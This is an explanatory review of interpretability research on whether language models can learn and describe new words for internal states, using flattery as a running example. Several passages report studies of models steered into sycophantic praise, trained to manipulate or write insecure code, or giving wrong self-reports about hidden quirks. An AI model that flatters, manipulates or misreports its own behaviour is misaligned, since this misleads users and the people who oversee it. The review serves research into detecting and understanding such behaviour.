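# Can language models coin useful words for their own internal representations?

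## What it would mean for a model to name its own internal states

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage one short piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. To produce text, a model computes with long lists of numbers, and people cannot tell what the numbers stand for by looking at them. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Researchers usually describe what they find in existing human words. For example, they might label a pattern "flattery" if it appears when a text is flattering. More recently, they have tried to get the words from the models, by training new words into them, asking them for terms, or having them turn their own numbers into sentences. It is not obvious that these words name anything inside the model, because a model can write fluently about itself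 whether or not what it writes is accurate.

### From text to numbers

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. Such a list is called a vector and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, processes the result and adds it to what was already there. The vector at one layer, for one piece of text, is called an activation. Partway up the stack, the activation at the end of a sentence carries information about the whole sentence and about what the model is likely to write next. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

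Flattery is a convenient example because several groups have looked for it. A researcher can run the model on many answers that flatter the user and many that don't, then average the activations within each group. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a vector, w. If activations had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for flattering text and (1, 1) for the rest, w would be (2, 0). To score a new text, the researcher multiplies its activation by w entry by entry and adds the products, so an activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5 and one of (1, 4) scores 2. The higher the score, the more flattering the text looks by this measure. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

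Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built a direction of this sort from answers to simple sums and factual questions, adding praise of the user ("You are fantastic") to some of them. They included decoys such as "perfectly adequate", which is phrased like praise but isn't praise, so that the direction would not just track certain words. In Qwen3-30B, an open model, the direction separated praising answers from the others by layer 8 and in later layers. The researchers also used the direction for steering, which means adding a multiple of w to the activation while the model writes (h′ = h + αw). This made the model praise users much more often but hardly changed how often it agreed with them.

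A probe also reads activations, but it is a small classifier that someone has to train. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes a probe for sycophancy in two small models and attempts to steer those models using the direction the probe learned.

Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern that seems to stand for one concept, and much of the field works on the hypothesis that features are directions. The flattery results fit that hypothesis but don't prove it in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues say there may be further structure that no single direction captures.

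Unlike averaging and probing, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to have the concept already. It is a separate network that learns to approximate each activation x as a sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, or feature, from a large learned dictionary, and each f is the strength with which that feature is active. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding x and the strengths themselves, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries therefore did not capture up to 35% of the variance.

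Feature 1M/847723, which Templeton and colleagues labelled "sycophantic praise", is most active on lines like "Your wisdom is unquestionable". The model's normal response to a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" was to point out that the saying is old. When the researchers set the feature to five times its maximum activation, the response called the user "an unmatched genius".

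Researchers disagree about whether interpretability needs such dictionaries. The usual argument for them is that models store more concepts than they have neurons (the individual units inside a layer), so a single neuron has no clear meaning. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), rejects this argument and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles", meaning a neuron's positive or negative side, have one main function. Templeton and colleagues had earlier found neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet much harder to interpret than dictionary features, though they used older tools and a different model. This dispute matters little for naming, because neurons, like dictionary features, are identified only by number and still need someone to name them.

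### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think that a familiar word is often the wrong name for a model's internal state. They assume, more than they defend, that people and machines divide up the world differently. In their view, some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that seem shared, such as sentiment or high-quality code, would probably differ on close inspection.

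Hewitt and colleagues take their examples of machine-only concepts from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game whose 37th move startled expert players. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move reflected a general pattern that people have yet to grasp. In chess, they cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. The chess work is good evidence that a machine can have teachable concepts that experts lack, but weaker evidence that a new word makes them teachable.

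Hewitt and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a two-way communication problem. People need to tell machines what they want (control) and grasp what machines have learned (understanding). Groups of people with different concepts coin words when they have to work together, and Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for communication between people and machines too.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a good new word has a middle level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful. The complete record of a network's arithmetic is also too detailed. Researchers already have it, and nobody counts that as understanding the network. A word like "thing" applies everywhere but gives the listener almost no information. "Doomscroll" and "vibe" survived because each is informative enough for its purpose and still fits many occasions.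 Hewitt and colleagues add that the concept should lie just beyond what the learner already knows, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, and that the word should combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Two of the largest interpretability groups have since moved away from the most detailed end of this scale. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for work on concrete problems, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Both teams based the change on what is useful for safety, not on vocabulary, so it is only indirect support.

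Another argument is that researchers are biased towards finding human-looking things in networks, and a familiar label makes it easy to stop looking. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write sentiment with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that its match with the human idea is partial and unexplored. Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a related worry in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They consider the methods for matching internal patterns with everyday psychological categories, such as belief and desire, too fragile, and want interpretability to start from behaviour.

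Research on sycophancy lends the premise some support. People use "sycophancy" for both flattering someone and going along with their mistakes. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), experts tend to agree that unwarranted praise is sycophantic but disagree about many other behaviors. In the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, the directions for praise and for agreement with false claims were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.2 at every layer. The directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones had a similarity of 0.99 in the early layers, but this fell to 0.07 by layer 25.

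There are also mismatches of the opposite kind. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a sycophancy direction, made by the same averaging method, that was also active on some real conversations in which users asked for romantic or sexual roleplay, which few people would call sycophancy. The model may group the two together, or the direction may be an impure measurement. Training on the conversations that activated it most made models more sycophantic, which is some evidence against pure noise, but that result is for the top-scoring conversations as a whole, not for the roleplay ones separately.

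### Do we already have the words?

Vennemeyer and colleagues described these results with existing words, "sycophantic praise" and "genuine agreement." This illustrates an objection that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim raise against their own argument. The objection is that people often extend their knowledge by combining words they already have, so interpretability needs a method for turning machine concepts into ordinary descriptions rather than new words.

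They reply that a description may well exist for any concept but could be long and cumbersome, and that a language without the word "house" would be a poor tool for talking about houses. This concedes more than their paper's title suggests. If a description is always available in principle, existing vocabulary can express machine concepts, and the dispute is over how much effort a short word saves. It could save a lot, since mathematics would be close to unworkable if everyone had to spell out its definitions each time. But that is a claim about efficiency, which experiments can test.

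The closest test so far gives the objection limited support. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small model new words for seven kinds of answer, then replaced each word with a longer description that the model had written of it. On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to the target, and the descriptions moved it 83% of the way. For flattery, the figures were 103% and 100%. The description did much worse in one case, where the new word made the model overuse "like" (32%, against 103% for the word). People had chosen all seven concepts and could already name them in English, so the experiment could not have found a concept that English handles badly. To count against the objection, an experiment would need to find a machine concept for which a new word works but no description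 of reasonable length does.

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on the same research, predicts that such cases will become common, since models build their concepts from trillions of tokens and many kinds of training. The flattery results provide little evidence for or against this prediction.

### Who does the coining

The claim that a model "coined a word" can describe quite different events, and they differ in how much the model contributes.

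People can choose a concept and train a new word for it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues did this for flattery. They collected flattering answers, added a token to the vocabulary and adjusted its embedding until including the token in a request produced such answers. The model contributed little to coining this word, since people decided what it was for and training set its embedding.

The model may instead pick its own term, either when someone asks for one or unprompted during training. When the same researchers asked a model for synonyms of a new word that stood for one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". This is an existing English word used in an odd new way, but asking for "a lack answer" did make the model's replies shorter.

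A second model may also label what it finds in the first. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The model under study supplied only its activations, and the labels came from another language model.

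Finally, two networks may develop a shared code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns an activation into text and another copy has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The text looks like English, but the training does not explicitly reward it for being readable or true. In principle, the two copies could come to use "flattery" for something unrelated to flattery, as long as both used it the same way.

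### Three questions to ask of any such word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim count a new word as a success if people can communicate something useful with it, for instance by controlling the model. They say openly that this leaves aside whether the word faithfully reflects a concept in the model. A word can be a good control knob and a bad name, so it helps to ask about the two separately, and about people separately again:

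- Does the term vary with a measurable internal state?
- Does using it change behaviour as its meaning predicts?
- Do people learn or do something with it that they could not before?

For a word meaning flattery, a test of variation would check that the word appears when the flattery direction is active and disappears when a researcher suppresses the direction. The word could fail because the direction is active where the word does not fit, or because it is inactive where the word does fit. Templeton and colleagues could measure the first kind of error for their labels by having another model rate how well the texts that activated a feature matched its description. The second was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of all the texts that should activate the feature, which is hard to produce for abstract concepts.

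The inputs that activate a feature are not enough to show how it affects behaviour. Templeton and colleagues had a feature that was active on bugs in computer code, and they noted that this showed only a response to bugs. To show that the feature influenced the model's output, they had to intervene. When they forced the feature up, the model produced a made-up error message for correct code. A word for an internal state must also let people predict behaviour from the word's meaning. "Lack" shortens answers when used as an instruction, but nobody would have guessed that from its meaning in English, so its success as an instruction does not make it a good description.

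Researchers most often skip the question of whether a term helps people understand the model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) make it central in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They want models to converse with people and adapt their explanations, as a teacher would, until people understand the model better. The grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's concepts show what success might look like. A term can do well on the other two questions without improving anyone's understanding. For example, the catalogue number 1M/847723 identifies a measurable state, and turning that feature up produces flattery, but people learn nothing about flattery from the number.

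## Teaching a frozen model a new word

The most direct way to give a model a new word is to add one to its vocabulary and train it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed this method, called neologism learning, when they argued for new words, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested it more extensively. The model stays frozen, which means that training adds one embedding per new word and leaves the existing parameters unchanged.

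### Two precedents

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced a similar method, textual inversion, for programs that make pictures from text. A user supplies a few pictures of an object or a style (three to five, according to *StylePrompter*, 2024), and training looks for the embedding of a "pseudo-word" that makes the program reproduce them. The user can then include the pseudo-word in new requests.

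Soft prompts, an earlier technique, are trainable vectors placed in front of the text that a frozen model reads. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, trace them to a 2021 paper by Lester and colleagues. They note that people usually train such a prefix for one task and cannot combine it with another without more training. A new word works in almost the same way mechanically. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim see the difference in how people use it, since the user decides whether to include the word and where in the sentence to put it. When a request leaves the word out, the model behaves exactly as it did before the word was added.

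### How the training works

To teach a model a new word for flattery, for example, the researchers first add a token to the vocabulary, such as "~flattery". The model receives only the token's embedding, so the spelling is just for people. They start that embedding as a copy of the embedding of an existing, unrelated word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues used "accurate" for new words about length and "single" for the rest.

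To build the training examples, the researchers took 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied instructions, and had a stronger model answer each one with an added request to "flatter the user in your answer as much as possible". These answers are the chosen responses, and the small model's default answers are the rejected ones. The researchers then replaced the request for flattery with "Give me a ~flattery answer", placed after the question. With three samples per question, this gave 2,100 training instances. None of them defines the word, so its meaning has to come from the answers that follow it, an idea that goes back to the linguist J. R. Firth.

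Training then adjusts the new embedding in small steps to lower a loss, which is a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. The loss is called APO-up. It is easiest to read with a score r for how much training has changed the probability of an answer y to a prompt x:

r(y) = β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

L = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) − log σ( r(chosen) )

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer with the current embedding, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The score is positive if the answer has become more likely. The constant β sets how much a given change counts. The function σ rises from 0 towards 1 as its input increases, so −log σ(z) is large when z is far below zero and shrinks towards zero as z grows.

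The first term comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train models on pairs of answers. It falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The second term falls only if the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was before training.

A small example shows why the loss has both terms. Before training, both scores are 0, each term is 0.69 and the loss is 1.39. Suppose training lowers the flattering answer's score to −1 and the ordinary answer's to −3. The first term drops to 0.13, so the loss would improve under DPO alone, even though the model is now less likely to write either answer. But the second term rises to 1.31, which brings the total to 1.44, higher than at the start. If the scores were 1 and −1 instead, the gap would be the same but the loss would be only 0.44.

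D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues had pointed out this weakness of DPO in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) and proposed a family of losses to address it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim ran into it in their first trials, where both answers lost probability and the model's text degenerated. The second term made training much more stable.

The first term subtracts the starting model's log ratio of chosen to rejected from the current model's. Both papers on neologism learning print a plus sign there, apparently by mistake. The minus sign appears in Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, a small replication on the open model Mistral 7B. Training one word in that model changes 4,096 numbers, while the light form of fine-tuning they compared it with changes about 3.4 million.

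### How well the words control a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim began with Gemma 2B, a very small open model from Google. To create a word that controls response length, they replaced "Ensure" with a new token in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". The model never met the length limits on their test instructions when asked in plain English, but it met them much more often with the new word.

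They also trained a diversity word on a larger model's successive attempts to answer the same question differently. They tested it on guessing a whole number from 1 to 9, a task unlike the training questions. Gemma 2B normally picks 5 or 7, so 100 guesses would include a given number only about 20% of the time on average. Adding the diversity word spread out the guesses and raised that chance considerably.

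Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues moved to a newer and somewhat larger model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and tested seven simple concepts on 100 new questions each. They measured how much of the gap between the default score and the training-data score the word closed: (score with the word − default score) / (training-data score − default score). A result above 100% means the trait was stronger than in the training data.

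| Concept | Measure | Default | Training data | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | words | 778 | 1,512 | 36% |
| Short text | words | 787 | 90 | 105% |
| Single sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% |
| Use of "like" | share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% |
| Flattery | judge's score, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% |
| Refusal | judge's score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% |
| Wrong answer | judge's score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% |

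The average is 92%, but it would be 101% without the word for long text, which raised the average answer to only about 1,040 words. A description of that word in ordinary English did about as badly (39%), so the problem may be that the model has trouble writing long answers, more than anything about the embedding.

The choice of loss mattered for some words. When the researchers trained the embedding only to make the chosen answers more likely, the average fell to 70%. The word for using "like" dropped from 103% to 30% and the word for flattery from 103% to 65%, while the words for short text and single sentence hardly changed.

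These scores measure only the trait, so an extremely flattering answer could score well and still be useless. The next test also measured answer quality, using five concepts drawn at random from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, including references to islands, forms of the word "write" and references to payments. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, reading fluently and following the instruction. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91. The payments word scored lowest. Its answers always brought in payments but did less of what the user had asked.

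Gemma-3-4B-IT wrote the training answers for this test itself when prompted with an English description of each concept. Those answers scored between 1.72 and 1.92, so the new word did about as well as the description on four of the five concepts. This is a good result for a single vector, but the answers' scores also show that the model could already produce all five concepts when given a description.

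Showing the model examples might be a fairer comparison for training. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples in the prompt, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and told the model to infer the meaning of a made-up word. On five of the simple concepts, Gemma-3-4B-IT closed 46% of the gap with examples, compared with 101% with the learned words. The larger Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96% from the examples alone, and Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 86%. Both Gemini-2.5 models did poorly on wrong answers, at about 40%. Training may therefore work better than examples mainly for small models.

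The simplest alternative to training a new word is to ask in plain English, which Park and colleagues tried on Mistral 7B. The word they trained to mean "answers under 50 words" closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for the English instruction. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the trained word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Someone who only wants to control the model would have little reason to train either word.

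### Combining words

Hewitt and colleagues first trained each word in only one sentence, "Give me a ~concept answer". The words closed 75% of the gap in other wordings, such as "Answer in a ~concept manner", and 52% when a request contained two of the words.

The researchers then trained the words in ten positive phrasings and six negative ones, mostly with about ten times as many training steps. For the negative phrasings ("Give me a not ~concept answer"), they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. The new training raised the figures to 96% for one word and 76% for two.

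The paper also reports high scores for negation, 76% with the original training and 89% with more phrasings. The score is 100 minus the percentage of the gap closed, so even a word that had no effect would score 100%. A score of 76% means that asking for an answer that was *not* flattering, for example, still moved the model about a quarter of the way towards flattery on average.

Training also tended to make the embedding vectors unusually long, which raised concerns about how they would behave in other text. To limit this, the paper added a penalty of 0.1 · max(‖e‖ − 1, 0), where ‖e‖ is the embedding's length, which applies only to lengths above 1. With the penalty, single words worked better still (105%), but requests with two words fell back to 54%. The paper doesn't explain why.

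Other groups have had similar trouble combining words. When Park and colleagues used both of their words to ask for a short, child-friendly answer, the answers were fairly short (84.5% of the gap) but not very child-friendly (23.4%).

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, concluded that a model needs a trained word for "and". They made tokens for 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in German or in 70 to 90 words. They trained each token so that the frozen model's output after it matched the output after an English instruction. They then trained a joining token on pairs of behaviours. They tested it on pairs with at least one behaviour that was not used to train it. Qwen3-8B satisfied both requests 62% of the time with the two tokens side by side, 66% with the ordinary word "and" between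 them, 77% with the joining token, and 72% with English instructions instead of tokens. On Gemma3-4B, English instructions did slightly better than the tokens with the joining token, 40% to 37%, and using tokens and instructions together reached 50%.

A new word seems to combine with others much more reliably if its training examples include such combinations. Berthon and colleagues trained 20-token words for skills, including two simple operations on strings of digits, and tested whether the model could combine each operation with a skill held out from training. When the training examples used only the new skill, the model got 36% of problems right for one operation and 46% for the other. When the examples mixed the new skill with up to two others, it got 85% and 72%. In a separate test, a 3-billion-parameter model could use words for two kinds of logical argument together, even though the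 words had been trained separately.

### Words for what a model prefers

Two other words come closer to a machine's own concept than words for traits people chose, because a model's scores determined which answers counted as examples.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma 2B answer each question seven times and rate its own answers from 1 to 5. They then trained a new word for "good", using the highest-rated answer to each question as the preferred example and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. When asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, with the new word in place of "good", the model wrote an effusive one. It refused a request for an "extremely not good" recipe, saying that cooking with hazardous ingredients is unsafe. This fits Gemma's own ratings, which were often lowest for refusals, even though the training had never included "not". But the difference in average ratings was modest,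 at 3.8 against 3.2.

The other word, "likely", stands for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Nobody knows how to describe this property fully in English. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained the word together with words for short answers and for answers containing more numbers, so that examples with several of these properties helped train several words at once. They compared the words with a prompt containing five examples. "Likely" alone produced more probable answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for the examples. When the researchers asked for all three properties, the harmonic mean of the success rates was 0.48 with the words and 0.39 with the examples. For short answers alone, the examples succeeded 92% of the time and the word 74%.

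The meaning of the word for "likely" is less clear. It may be partly a second word for brevity, since short answers tend to be more probable and 63% of the answers to "likely" requests were also short. The word for "short" produced more probable answers 72% of the time, slightly more often than the word for "likely" did. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the model was not just shortening its answers, since only 4% were short when they asked for likely answers with more numbers. But only 24% of the answers in that condition were more probable, so most of the effect on probability had disappeared too.

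### From a control word to a name

The loss depends only on the probabilities of answers, so nothing in the training explicitly ties a word to an internal state. Hewitt and colleagues also blocked their models from writing the new words by setting the words' scores to minus infinity whenever the model chose its next token. A person could ask for ~flattery, but the model could not write the word to point out flattery in a text.

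Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, removed this restriction. They wanted words for undesirable traits, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, to use in safety training. They gave each new token an output vector so that a model could write it. They also added training questions in which the model had to name the distinctive behaviour in an answer, say whether the trait was present, or judge which of two answers had more of it.

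A pilot on two small Qwen models tested whether a new word let the model recognise the trait and make consistent comparisons. Words trained only on requests like "Give me a [word] answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. Words also trained on questions of the kind used in the test passed for every model and concept, except in one run that fell just short. This is the strongest evidence so far that the original recipe produces words that control the model's answers but don't name the trait, though the pilot covered only three concepts.

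Even the better-trained words were easier to recognise than to produce. These tests used models of 27 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), much larger than those in the earlier studies but still far from the largest in use. Recognition and comparison were at least 93% accurate for every trait except harassment, but on Gemma, naming was only 44% to 65% accurate for the words for reckless sports and financial advice.

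The trained words were also weak as instructions. When a word was used alone as the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation), it made a reckless answer at most about five times more likely relative to a safe one on Qwen, and no more likely on Gemma. An English sentence asking for dangerous advice raised the ratio at least fiftyfold. A word on its own was an unfamiliar kind of prompt, so this test may understate what the words can do, but recognising a trait and producing it on request seem to need separate training.

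Africa and Holmes compared the activations that the extreme-sports word produced in each frozen model with those produced by about 1,040 ordinary prompts, most of them single random tokens. The new word's activations lay among the others in Gemma and OLMo, and were clearly separate only in Qwen. Even in Qwen, a longer English description might have produced activations closer to the new word's than the random tokens did.

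## Asking the model what its new word means

In neologism learning, a new word is trained on example answers, without a definition. Hewitt and colleagues found that a model can often still describe the word when asked, which they call self-verbalization. For example, Gemma-3-4B-IT wrote that the answers associated with a word trained on wrong answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". An accurate description would make a control word more like a name.

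### How to ask

The simplest request is for synonyms. It begins "Before you answer, give a list of 5 synonyms for ~flattery" and may add a reason, such as "I am trying to understand your behavior". It ends with the training sentence "Give me a ~flattery answer", so that the word appears in the context used to train its embedding. The researchers also write the start of the model's reply ("Okay, here's a list of 5 synonyms"), which steers the model toward producing a list without hinting at its contents.

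One word can't express much, so Hewitt and colleagues also wrote a questionnaire. Its twelve questions consist of four requests, each in three versions that give different reasons or no reason. Gemma is asked to give synonyms, describe what ~flattery responses are, describe the sentiment it will respond with, and write an instruction that would cause its behaviour. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, then reads these answers, along with Gemma's answers to nearly the same questions without the new word, and condenses them into one instruction. The long descriptions in the experiments are Gemini's summaries of what Gemma wrote.

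Gemma's answers varied widely in quality. It correctly explained that the single-sentence word meant one self-contained sentence with no introduction or extra context. It did badly when asked directly about the flattery word, once describing a "deliberate, almost robotic, and often overly formal way of speaking" and twice a playful way of avoiding a straight answer. Questions about sentiment worked better, and in one reply Gemma promised "playful admiration".

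Many of the synonyms seem to come from the words the researchers used as starting points. The "like" word started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The flattery word also started from "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "individual". The single-sentence embedding started from "accurate", and one of Gemma's replies gave an example of an "accurate" answer, although nobody had mentioned accuracy. A self-verbalization can evidently describe what was in the embedding before training as well as what training added.

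Park and colleagues got more sensible lists from Mistral 7B, such as "childlike" and "simple" for their child-friendly word, "~kidmode". When they asked for a description of that word, the model sometimes invented others, including "Poornessily", which it explained as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write "~kidmode", rather than words coined for a concept the model had learned. They had not blocked the model from writing the new token, which it had never seen in an answer.

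### Why a model might be able to answer

Self-verbalization is a case of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model learns something that its training examples imply but never state, and can use it later without those examples in its prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model then scored well above a baseline at identifying the city as Paris and answering questions about its country and food. When given up to 200 examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, so the fine-tuned model had probably worked out the city during training.

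*Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) showed something similar for behaviour. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to take economic risks, write insecure code or manipulate someone into saying a target word. The models could then describe these tendencies, although no training example had described them. Hewitt and colleagues point out that most of these descriptions were structured, or were just a higher probability for a word such as "risky", whereas the models in their own study wrote free text.

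A new word is a stricter case because the model itself does not change, and everything it can report about the word has to come from one vector. Some evidence suggests that one vector is enough. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) found that in many known cases, fine-tuning essentially adds a constant steering vector that pushes the model towards a general concept. Bozoukov and colleagues tested this on self-description. After they fine-tuned a model on insecure code, 85% of its answers about itself reflected the habit of writing such code, compared with 87% when they used only a steering vector.

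This suggests that a model may not need to examine itself to describe what it has learned. A vector that pushes it towards the concept of risk should make it choose risky bets and also write "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The same may be true of a new word, though a word's embedding enters the model only at the first layer and only where the word occurs. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risk-taking and insecure code were almost unrelated, and that using one in the other's setting produced the right self-description only 10% to 22% of the time. A model that can describe one learned concept may therefore be unable to describe another.

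Self-description often fails. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 never learned some of the mathematical functions, and smaller models were unreliable on complex structures. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, up to 14 billion parameters, to have various quirks and asked them general questions about their behaviour. At every size, the models reported the quirk less than 10% of the time. Extra training in self-reporting raised this to 77% for the largest model. But in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that where this extra training missed a behaviour, the model consistently reported a wrong one.

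Hewitt and colleagues had an advantage over these studies because their questions contained the word that triggers the behaviour. But Hewitt writes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the conditions for success are unknown, and wonders whether concepts that depend less on particular words are harder to describe.

### Putting the description back

A self-verbalization may be a hallucination, so Hewitt and colleagues check it with plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the model's description. If the description is a synonym, the request becomes something like "Give me an unmatched answer". They then calculate how much of the gap between the default score and the training-data score the description closes, as they did for the new word.

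| Concept | Learned word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | detailed, −1% | voluminous, 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | exact, 36% | identical, 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | statement, 86% | statement, 86% |
| Use of "like" | 103% | 32% | solitary, 2% | single, 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | unmatched, 17% | unparalleled, 33% |
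| Refusal | 95% | 76% | ineffective, 23% | nonfunctional, 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | small, 13% | tiny, 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions do nearly as well as the learned words, and the synonyms do much worse. The 39% for synonyms is generous because it uses whichever synonym scored highest. Scores above 100% also make the descriptions look slightly better. With scores capped at 100%, the averages would be 90% for the learned words and 78% for the descriptions.

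Gemma's twelve replies about the "like" word never mention frequent use of "like", although it made up 9% of the words in the training answers. Several describe "a focus on individual elements" or a single isolated thought, which is probably another trace of the starting word. Yet many of the replies use "like" heavily, as in "I'm more like, a collection of data". Gemini's summary mostly specified a solitary, awkward tone and short sentences, but it also mentioned fillers such as "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked this up from how Gemma wrote. If so, even the 32% is due more to Gemma's writing style than to its description of the word.

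The perfect score for flattery may have the same weakness. Gemma's direct descriptions of the word were wrong, but every question ended by asking for a ~flattery answer, so its replies were also full of compliments ("You're clearly a sharp thinker"). Gemini's summary begins with an instruction to compliment the user warmly, which Gemini could have learned from those compliments. To test this, one could give Gemini ordinary ~flattery answers, with no questions about meaning, and see whether the instruction it writes works equally well.

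### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

Plug-in evaluation grew out of an informal early experiment. Gemma had learned a word for single-sentence answers, and the researchers asked it to "List 10 synonyms for this word". It incorrectly replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and gave ten suggestions with similar meanings, including "no", "void" and "lack". The researchers had hoped for something like "concise" and at first saw the answer as a failure.

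Then they tried "Give me a lack answer". Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, against 1.2 in the training data:

(15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = −27.1 / −41.7 ≈ 0.65

So "lack" closed about 65% of the gap. When asked for a "lack" answer about tiramisu, Gemma reduced most of the recipe to "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt thinks "lack" describes the learned word better than "single-sentence" does, because a plain request for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce this terse tone.

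"Lack" is missing from the paper's tables of synonyms, probably because they come from a later run. The best word there for single-sentence answers is "statement", at 7.0 sentences (86%). "Lack" would have come third, behind "assertion" (71%) and just ahead of "text" (60%). The early run used the simpler loss, which only makes the chosen answers more likely, and its question left out the sentence from training. The two runs had no synonyms in common, although both embeddings stood for single-sentence answers. A list of synonyms therefore depends heavily on the embedding and on how someone asks for it.

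"Lack" also worked on another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. When the researchers asked it for "lack" answers, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. The figures for Gemma are means, so the two drops are not directly comparable. Hewitt and colleagues call a word like "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it affects models as the learned word does but people see no connection between the two words.

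*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) describes a precedent, prompts that are gibberish to people but make models behave much as an ordinary prompt does. These prompts also transfer between models. According to *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), Rakotonirina and colleagues found in 2023 that the machine-generated prompts that transfer best contain more English words. An ordinary English word like "lack" might transfer for the same reason.

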